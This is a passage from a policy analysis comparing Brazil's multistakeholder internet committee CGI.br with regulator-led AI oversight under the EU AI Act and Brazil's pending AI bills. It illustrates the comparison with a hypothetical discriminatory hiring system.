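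Brazil has also tried a multi-sector committee for AI, to oversee its 2021 national AI strategy. García and Venturini cite research by Luca Belli and colleagues on four of the committee's meetings that year. Government made up 42% of those present at the first meeting and business associations almost 25%, and the pattern continued. Although the large government presence is unsurprising given that the science ministry ran the committee, it shows that including several sectors doesn't produce balance by itself, and it supports the case for CGI.br's elections.

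In *Lessons from Internet Governance to AI Governance*, a report from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez (2024) argue that real participation requires that people be able to affect the agenda and the outcome, and that attending or sending comments is not enough. They ask for travel funding, clear criteria for choosing participants, and a way to trace what happened to each contribution.

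One of their examples is a UN regional commission's working group on AI, in which their organisation worked hard to redesign a questionnaire on governments' use of algorithms. Governments could choose whether to answer it, and when the report came out the group didn't know of any that had. Their complaints are about international forums. CGI.br, with its minutes and its grants for people attending its events, does rather well by their standards. (Venturini is co-director of Derechos Digitales and García coordinated its research, so the participation figures and this definition come from the same advocacy group.)

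### The São Paulo guidelines

The most detailed reply to complaints about unequal influence is a set of procedures, the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines. Delegates adopted them in April 2024 at NETmundial+10, a conference that CGI.br hosted. The first of the thirteen guidelines concerns imbalances of power between participants. eTrade for all's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* uses the term "fake multistakeholderism" for talks in which a trillion-dollar company and a marginalised community sit at the same table and nobody addresses the imbalance between them. The guidelines come with twelve practical steps for organisers, which include defining the issue, identifying who has a stake in it, sharing information, helping people talk to one another, drafting the outcome together and taking decisions openly.

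At a workshop in May 2025, Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official who helped to organise the conference, described the drafting. According to Digital Watch's *Workshop 11* (2025), the drafters discussed at length whether to name big technology companies and the global North and South, and in the end they didn't. Another organiser, Bruna Santos, argued that consensus should be treated critically where power is unequal, because consensus can silence minorities. CGI.br should take that warning seriously because it relies heavily on consensus.

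NETmundial+10 (2024) drew 154 written contributions and more than 700 participants. Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez report that governments sent only 6.49% of the responses to the consultation, against 40.26% from civil society. That is a welcome change from the usual UN process, but governments would have to apply many of the guidelines, and few governments helped write them.

There seems to be no published evaluation showing that a process that followed the guidelines gave weaker groups more influence, though several organisations have said they might test them. Switzerland planned to use them to assess its national internet governance forum, which attracts 200 to 300 people, and Cancio hoped to report results later in 2025. InternetNZ, which runs New Zealand's domain, said in *Strengthening Multistakeholder Internet Governance at NETmundial+10* that it would consider how to test them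 in its own work. Two years after the conference, people were still discussing how to use the guidelines. UNCTAD's *CSTD side event* (2026) was a workshop on putting them into practice, and its organisers admitted that the use of multistakeholder approaches "remains uneven". In July 2026, CGI.br held a session on applying them more widely, listed as ITU's *From Ideas to Action* (2026).

CGI.br could test them on itself. It has elections, minutes and a budget to examine, and it promotes the guidelines abroad.

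At the May 2025 workshop, Jacques Beglinger, who used to run the Swiss forum's secretariat, advised showing that the method works in internet governance before taking it to other fields. Otherwise, he feared, people would fight about multistakeholder governance in every negotiation. Marília Maciel of the Diplo foundation saw a drawback in waiting, because officials who know nothing of internet governance are already making digital policy, for example in trade talks. Maciel's point seems stronger for AI, because Brazil's Congress will decide on its own timetable whether to regulate it. Beglinger's caution is still a good reason to begin with an advisory seat.

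### Representation, democracy and results as fictions

Jeanette Hofmann, a German political scientist, made a more general argument in 2016 when she compared ICANN and the IGF. As García summarises it, multistakeholder governance owes much of its legitimacy to "fictions", stories that guide what people expect and do, although practice never fully matches them. Hofmann was not writing about CGI.br, and the three fictions fit it to different degrees.

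Multistakeholder bodies fall short of the claim that they represent everyone. ICANN and the IGF use elaborate quotas for regions and sectors, but individual users and non-commercial groups still have too little weight, and the categories often hide people's real positions. Much of this applies to CGI.br. Individual users have no vote, and Anastácio notes that a civil society representative may sometimes defend a business position. The committee does elect its business members separately, which gives trade associations less reason to pass as civil society.

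The claim that multistakeholder bodies make world politics more democratic is also a fiction. ICANN consults widely, but its board keeps broad powers, while the Internet Governance Forum is open to all but makes no binding decisions. CGI.br has less need of this fiction because, as an adviser in a country with an elected Congress, it doesn't have to represent the voters. If it wanted binding power over AI developers, it would have to explain why a few hundred organisations should choose the people who hold that power.

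Hofmann's third fiction is that including more groups leads to better policy. She found signs of bias towards governments and commercial interests at ICANN, and a preference for talk over action at the IGF. García concludes that results depend on clear rules about authority, accountability and stable funding, not on the multistakeholder label. Of these, CGI.br clearly has stable funding. Its supporters can also cite its ten principles, which took a year and a half to negotiate. One of Anastácio's interviewees offered them as proof that slow consensus is worthwhile. But a single success, described by an insider, can't show that a ministry consulting the same people would have done worse.

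Anastácio replies that the Portuguese term, *multissetorialismo*, lacks the commercial overtones of "stakeholder", and that Brazilians have long used similar methods in health policy and city budgets. On this view, the model is part of an established democratic tradition and doesn't distract from politics or weaken accountability. This fairly answers the charge that CGI.br imported a fashionable idea, especially as the committee is older than ICANN, but it doesn't answer Hofmann's question about results.

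### Critics in Brazil

The main recent attack on CGI.br in Brazil is Silas Câmara's bill to put the committee under Anatel. The bill has little to do with AI, and technology industry groups opposed it. At the May 2025 workshop, Luis Fernando Castro, a lawyer and former CGI.br member, cited the bill as a threat to the committee's independence. On AI, the sharpest doubts have come from within the committee, such as Henrique Faulhaber's complaint about its AI working group. Civil society groups have mostly directed their complaints about participation at Congress.

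Câmara's bill fits a wider trend. García cites Julia Pohle and Mauro Santaniello, who argue that over the past decade the language of digital sovereignty has begun to compete with that of multistakeholder governance. Digital sovereignty puts states back at the centre, and the idea gained strength after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how extensively the United States was spying on other countries' communications. Sovereignty was also one of the main topics at the Chamber's AI hearings, where many speakers worried about Brazil's dependence on foreign infrastructure and models.

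Critics may see a committee with elected business members as too weak to stand up to foreign companies. CGI.br's defenders can reply that the federal government is already its largest bloc, and that Brazil responded to Snowden's revelations by hosting the first NETmundial conference as well as by asserting its sovereignty. This reply is convincing for principles and diplomacy, but less so when the task is to make a foreign developer hand over documents or withdraw a product.

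## Oversight led by a regulator: the EU AI Act and Brazil's bills

Under regulator-led oversight, a public authority has the legal power to investigate companies, order changes and impose penalties. Making a foreign developer hand over documents is routine work for such an authority. The European Union has adopted this approach for AI, and Brazil's Congress is considering it. CGI.br also supports it, backing the ANPD as coordinator of the Brazilian system.

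### Why an authority needs legal powers

The main argument for oversight led by a regulator is that a committee can only ask companies for their records. The committee would need those records because a fair AI system and a discriminatory one can look the same from outside. Companies with nothing to hide may agree to share them, but others have reason to refuse, so the committee will learn least about the companies that most need oversight.

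CGI.br's process is also poorly suited to deciding individual cases. The committee amends a text until nobody objects, which suits general guidelines. But if it had to decide whether a company had broken the law, that company's own trade association might have helped elect one of the members. The company should also be able to answer the charge and appeal. Both Brazilian bills would give companies a chance to defend themselves when a regulator reassesses how risky their systems are.

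In a preliminary analysis of PL 2338/2023, the ANPD called itself a key authority for regulating AI because it protects privacy and personal data. The agency has a stake in this claim, but many of the AI systems that affect people's rights do use personal data. The argument is weaker for other dangers, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

Digital Watch's *Multistakeholder platform regulation and the Global South* (2023) summarises a debate about digital platforms held that year. Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, thought a single regulator for everything digital was unworkable, because platforms affect fields as different as labour and competition. She wanted the law to require agencies to cooperate, since cooperation doesn't arise by itself, and expected digital regulators to have formal ways of consulting the public. An audience member objected that decisions shared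 by several authorities take longer and tend towards soft rules. That is a fair worry about Brazil's AI bills, which divide the work among many regulators.

### The EU's authorities and advisers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful and safe, supervise most AI systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. Each member state sends a representative to the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the rules consistently.

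Fines under the EU AI Act depend on the offence. A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For smaller companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

Stakeholders have an official advisory role in this system. The Commission appoints an advisory forum from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum meets at least twice a year, gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and publishes an annual report.

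The experts on a separate scientific panel must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. CGI.br has no comparable way to trigger an investigation. However, organisations outside government elect eleven of CGI.br's members, whereas the Commission chooses all of the forum's members except the permanent ones.

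Much of this is still untested. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and EU lawmakers took up the amendments in 2026. The Commission also wanted the AI Office to supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would move some cases from national authorities to Brussels. It did not propose giving the advisory forum any decision-making power.

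### Brazil's two bills

Brazil has two AI bills because its constitution bars members of Congress from initiating a reorganisation of the executive branch, the same rule that technology industry groups invoked against Silas Câmara's bill. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, so the government introduced PL 6237/2025 to avoid a challenge on this ground, according to CGI.br.

The bills agree on most of what the ANPD would do. It would issue binding general rules on what companies must disclose about their AI, how they assess its effects on people, and how they report serious incidents. Existing regulators, such as Anatel for telecoms, would supervise AI in their own sectors, and the ANPD would cover every activity that has no regulator of its own.

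The two bills differ on who is in charge. PL 2338 makes the ANPD the coordinator of the national system, the SIA. PL 6237 puts a new body, the Brazilian Council for AI (CBIA), above the ANPD. Marques Junior (2025) submitted the full text of PL 6237 to the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers for study in *Indicação nº 121/2025*. Under that text, the CBIA would consist of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. It would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sector regulators to carry out, and could require them to consider updating the list of high-risk uses.

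This weakens one of the usual arguments for a regulator, its distance from day-to-day politics. If the government filled all the places, ministers would outnumber the ANPD five to one on the body that sets its guidelines. There is a reasonable case for giving ministers this influence, because elected governments should decide how much a country spends on AI or how it protects workers. But ministries also buy and promote AI systems, and the ANPD might have to investigate them.

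Both bills include an advisory body called CRIA, but the letters stand for different names. In PL 6237 it is the Committee on AI Regulation and Innovation, the body of outside advisers that CGI.br wants to join. In PL 2338 it is the Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation, a name that suggests a meeting place for regulators. CGI.br's technical note on PL 6237 describes the two as having the same membership, but it takes that description from PL 6237. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reproduces Article 45 of PL 2338 in its proposals for amending the bill. The article leaves the list of members to a federal decree and mentions only "bodies and entities". PL 6237 also leaves the list to a decree, but adds "persons".

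The government could therefore give CGI.br its seat by decree, without changing the wording of PL 6237, but a later government could remove it just as easily. Other groups have wanted firmer guarantees. A report from the Senado Federal describes an amendment by Senator Laércio Oliveira that would have given business confederations three seats in the SIA. Article 45 as the Senate passed it does not include these seats.

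Both bills call the second advisory body the Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA). PL 6237 requires its members to be independent of the industries that the SIA would regulate. PL 2338 specifies little about its membership but gives it the more ambitious task of guiding and supervising the development of AI "technically and scientifically". Data Privacy Brasil would make CECIA more like CGI.br, with a balance of government, business, civil society and academia and attention to region, gender and race. It also wants the ANPD to provide a permanent secretariat and a budget, which is sensible given how much CGI.br's own research depends on steady funding.

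The table compares the four designs.

| | CGI.br | EU AI Act | PL 2338/2023 | PL 6237/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Its 21 members, by general agreement, on guidelines | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models | The ANPD as coordinator, and sector regulators | The CBIA on policy; the ANPD and sector regulators on rules and cases |
| **Who advises** | CGI.br is itself an adviser | AI Board, advisory forum, scientific panel | CRIA (regulatory cooperation) and CECIA | CRIA (civil society, business, affected people) and CECIA |
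| **Who can investigate and fine** | Nobody | National authorities and the Commission; fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | The ANPD and sector regulators; fines up to R$50 million per infringement | The same regulators, but the bill sets no amounts |
| **Who pays** | Owners of .br names, through NIC.br | EU and national budgets | Public budgets | Public budgets; the bill has no funding article |
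| **How outsiders take part** | Organisations elect 11 members | The Commission appoints most of the forum; anyone can complain to an authority | Participation before regulators add high-risk uses; anonymous complaints | The same, plus a CRIA whose members the government names |

PL 6237 has some good procedural rules that the table leaves out. Before the ANPD issues general rules, it must consult the other members of the SIA, including CRIA and CECIA, and publish its analysis of their comments. This would partly address the complaint that nobody can trace what happens to a contribution. The advisers' influence would still be limited, because they could suggest a new high-risk category, but only the CBIA, the ANPD and the sector regulators could formally propose one.

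### Where the bills stand

Neither bill was law in early December 2026. In June, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, ruled out an early vote on PL 2338 and wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, was still drafting his report. In July, the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill by 1 October.

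The bill was still stalled on 23 November. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, the columnist Leitão (2026) blames a group of deputies aligned with the large platforms. Leitão says they plan to delay the vote as long as possible, then strip down the text and leave the difficult questions to later regulation. Motta's wish for a deal with the Senate is a simpler explanation for at least part of the delay, though both explanations could be true.

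PL 6237 has moved even less. The government introduced it on 8 December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025) lists no later step. A year on, the committee that CGI.br is asking to join has not been created.

### A hiring system that discriminates

Suppose a retailer in São Paulo uses software to screen job applications. The software isn't given applicants' race, but it has learned to mark down certain postcodes, and it rejects Black applicants much more often than equally qualified white ones. One rejected Black applicant hears about similar rejections from friends and suspects the software.

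A committee like CGI.br could address the general problem by surveying employers, bringing software makers and trade unions together, and publishing guidelines on testing such systems for bias. If it invited the retailer to explain its software, the retailer could decline. The committee could not see the rejected applications or stop the retailer from using the software, and it would not rule on the applicant's case. Its guidelines might help later applicants if employers followed them or a regulator adopted them.

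The ANPD could do much more under PL 2338. The Senate's text lists recruitment among the high-risk uses and covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion, such as a postcode, disadvantages one group. Hiring has no regulator of its own, so the ANPD would handle the case unless the government had named another authority. The applicant could complain anonymously. The ANPD could then order an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system affects people's rights, and carry out or require an audit. If it found discrimination, it could negotiate a binding settlement, fine the retailer or suspend the system.

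One weakness of the bill is that Article 12 lets companies choose whether to assess a system's level of risk before using it, so the retailer might never have checked. CGI.br objects to this in its detailed note on PL 2338, the one its members were still arguing over in February. It points out that a law based on risk makes little sense if companies don't have to find out how risky their systems are, and proposes a compulsory check, with a simpler version for small companies and low-impact systems. Another weakness is that the ANPD's express power to ask about training data covers only public bodies, so it would have to rely on an audit for a private retailer.

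PL 6237 alone would not help the applicant much, because it gives the ANPD full power to make rules, inspect and punish but places almost no duties on companies. Without PL 2338, the ANPD would have little to enforce beyond existing law. Under Brazil's data protection act, the applicant can already ask the company to review a decision that software made alone. If the company cites trade secrets and refuses to explain its criteria, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination.

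If the retailer were in Lisbon, the EU Act would also treat its screening software as high-risk. A developer who thinks a listed system is harmless can claim an exception, but must document the reasons and register the system. Software that profiles people does not qualify for the exception. Once the high-risk rules apply, the applicant could complain to the Portuguese market surveillance authority and ask the retailer to explain the software's role in the decision. The authority could obtain technical documents, training data and, in some cases, the source code. A body that protects equality rights could also demand documents and, if they weren't enough, ask the authority to arrange tests of the software.

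The authority could order the developer to correct the software or take it off the market throughout the country, which would protect applicants to other companies too. A fine could reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The applicant would still need to go to court under anti-discrimination law to get compensation.

In each country the case depends on staff with the skill and time to test a model. The EU Act requires governments to give their authorities enough money and expertise, but a government can neglect that duty. A committee could help a regulator here. CGI.br's engineers impressed Brazilian officials at the workshops on age checks, and the engineers could do similar work on detecting bias.

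### Combining a committee with a regulator

Brazil has already combined the two forms for network neutrality. The Marco Civil allows exceptions only for essential technical reasons and emergency services. Article 9 leaves the details to a presidential decree. The president must consult both CGI.br and Anatel before issuing it, but may disregard their advice.

The resulting decree, number 8.771 of 2016, went further. It made Anatel responsible for inspecting providers' traffic management and investigating violations, and required it to take CGI.br's guidelines into account. So the committee helps interpret the rule and the regulator enforces it. This is probably the best Brazilian precedent for AI, and it gives CGI.br a firmer position than a seat on CRIA would, because the regulator has to consider its guidelines. But neutrality is a technical question about networks, which CGI.br knows well,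 and it would have more difficulty establishing its authority on hiring software.

The fullest academic study of CGI.br and Anatel is Araujo Monteiro Neto's doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, *The Operation of Multistakeholderism in Brazilian Internet Governance* (2018). It compares how the two bodies make policy, follows both through the drafting of the neutrality rule, and then looks at the first NETmundial conference. Araujo Monteiro Neto concludes that the multistakeholder method works by balancing inclusion, expertise and consensus. Seeking consensus eases the tension between including everyone and relying on experts, and under the best conditions it makes rules more innovative and more legitimate.

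The qualification about the best conditions matters because the thesis examines only one country, whose committee is unusually well established. Its cases concern the writing of rules and principles, so they support giving CGI.br a part in drafting rules for AI but can't show how such a committee would handle a company that breaks those rules.

Platform regulation has been a harder test of CGI.br's method because it involves richer companies and deeper disagreements. In 2023 the committee held a public consultation on how Brazil should regulate digital platforms. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #39 Multistakeholder approach to platform regulation in Brazil* (2024) records a presentation of the results. About 140 organisations sent nearly 1,400 contributions, of which 41% came from the third sector, 39.5% from the scientific and technical community, 15% from business and 4% from government. Business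 had a far larger share in Brazil's consultations on AI. CGI.br seems to attract the groups that were least represented in those consultations, although one organisation could send many contributions, so the percentages don't show how many organisations from each sector took part.

Most participants in the consultation wanted heavier duties for the largest platforms, but the associations representing those platforms did not. Nearly everyone favoured making data portable between services, though they disagreed about how. The associations thought existing competition law was enough, while most other groups wanted new rules. Participants also disagreed about whether the state or the companies should lead regulation, and whether to concentrate decisions in one institution. The consultation and the work around it took more than two years and usefully clarified these disagreements, but did not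 resolve them.

Congress has also considered giving CGI.br a formal role in platform regulation. The 2023 version of PL 2630/2020, known as the fake news bill, would have had CGI.br conduct studies and propose guidelines for the platforms' codes of conduct. This role was again advisory, and the bill did not settle who would punish a platform that ignored its code. Opponents blocked the bill that year on free speech grounds.

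A newer bill would give an existing authority the power to punish and add outside advisers. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed PL 4675/2025, which would create a unit for digital markets inside Cade, the competition authority. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* reports that the unit would investigate and Cade's tribunal would decide which special duties to impose on large platforms. A council with members from universities and non-profits would advise the unit. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have given Congress the final word on which companies face the special duties.

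CGI.br's staff had proposed a multistakeholder council for Cade in a draft note on the same bill in May. The Chamber's version resembles that proposal, although the official summary mentions no business members, no elections and no safeguard against Cade ignoring the advice. The bill now goes to the Senate. Its passage in the Chamber suggests that the deputies who have delayed the AI bill can be outvoted, since Leitão says they were trying to hold back this bill too.
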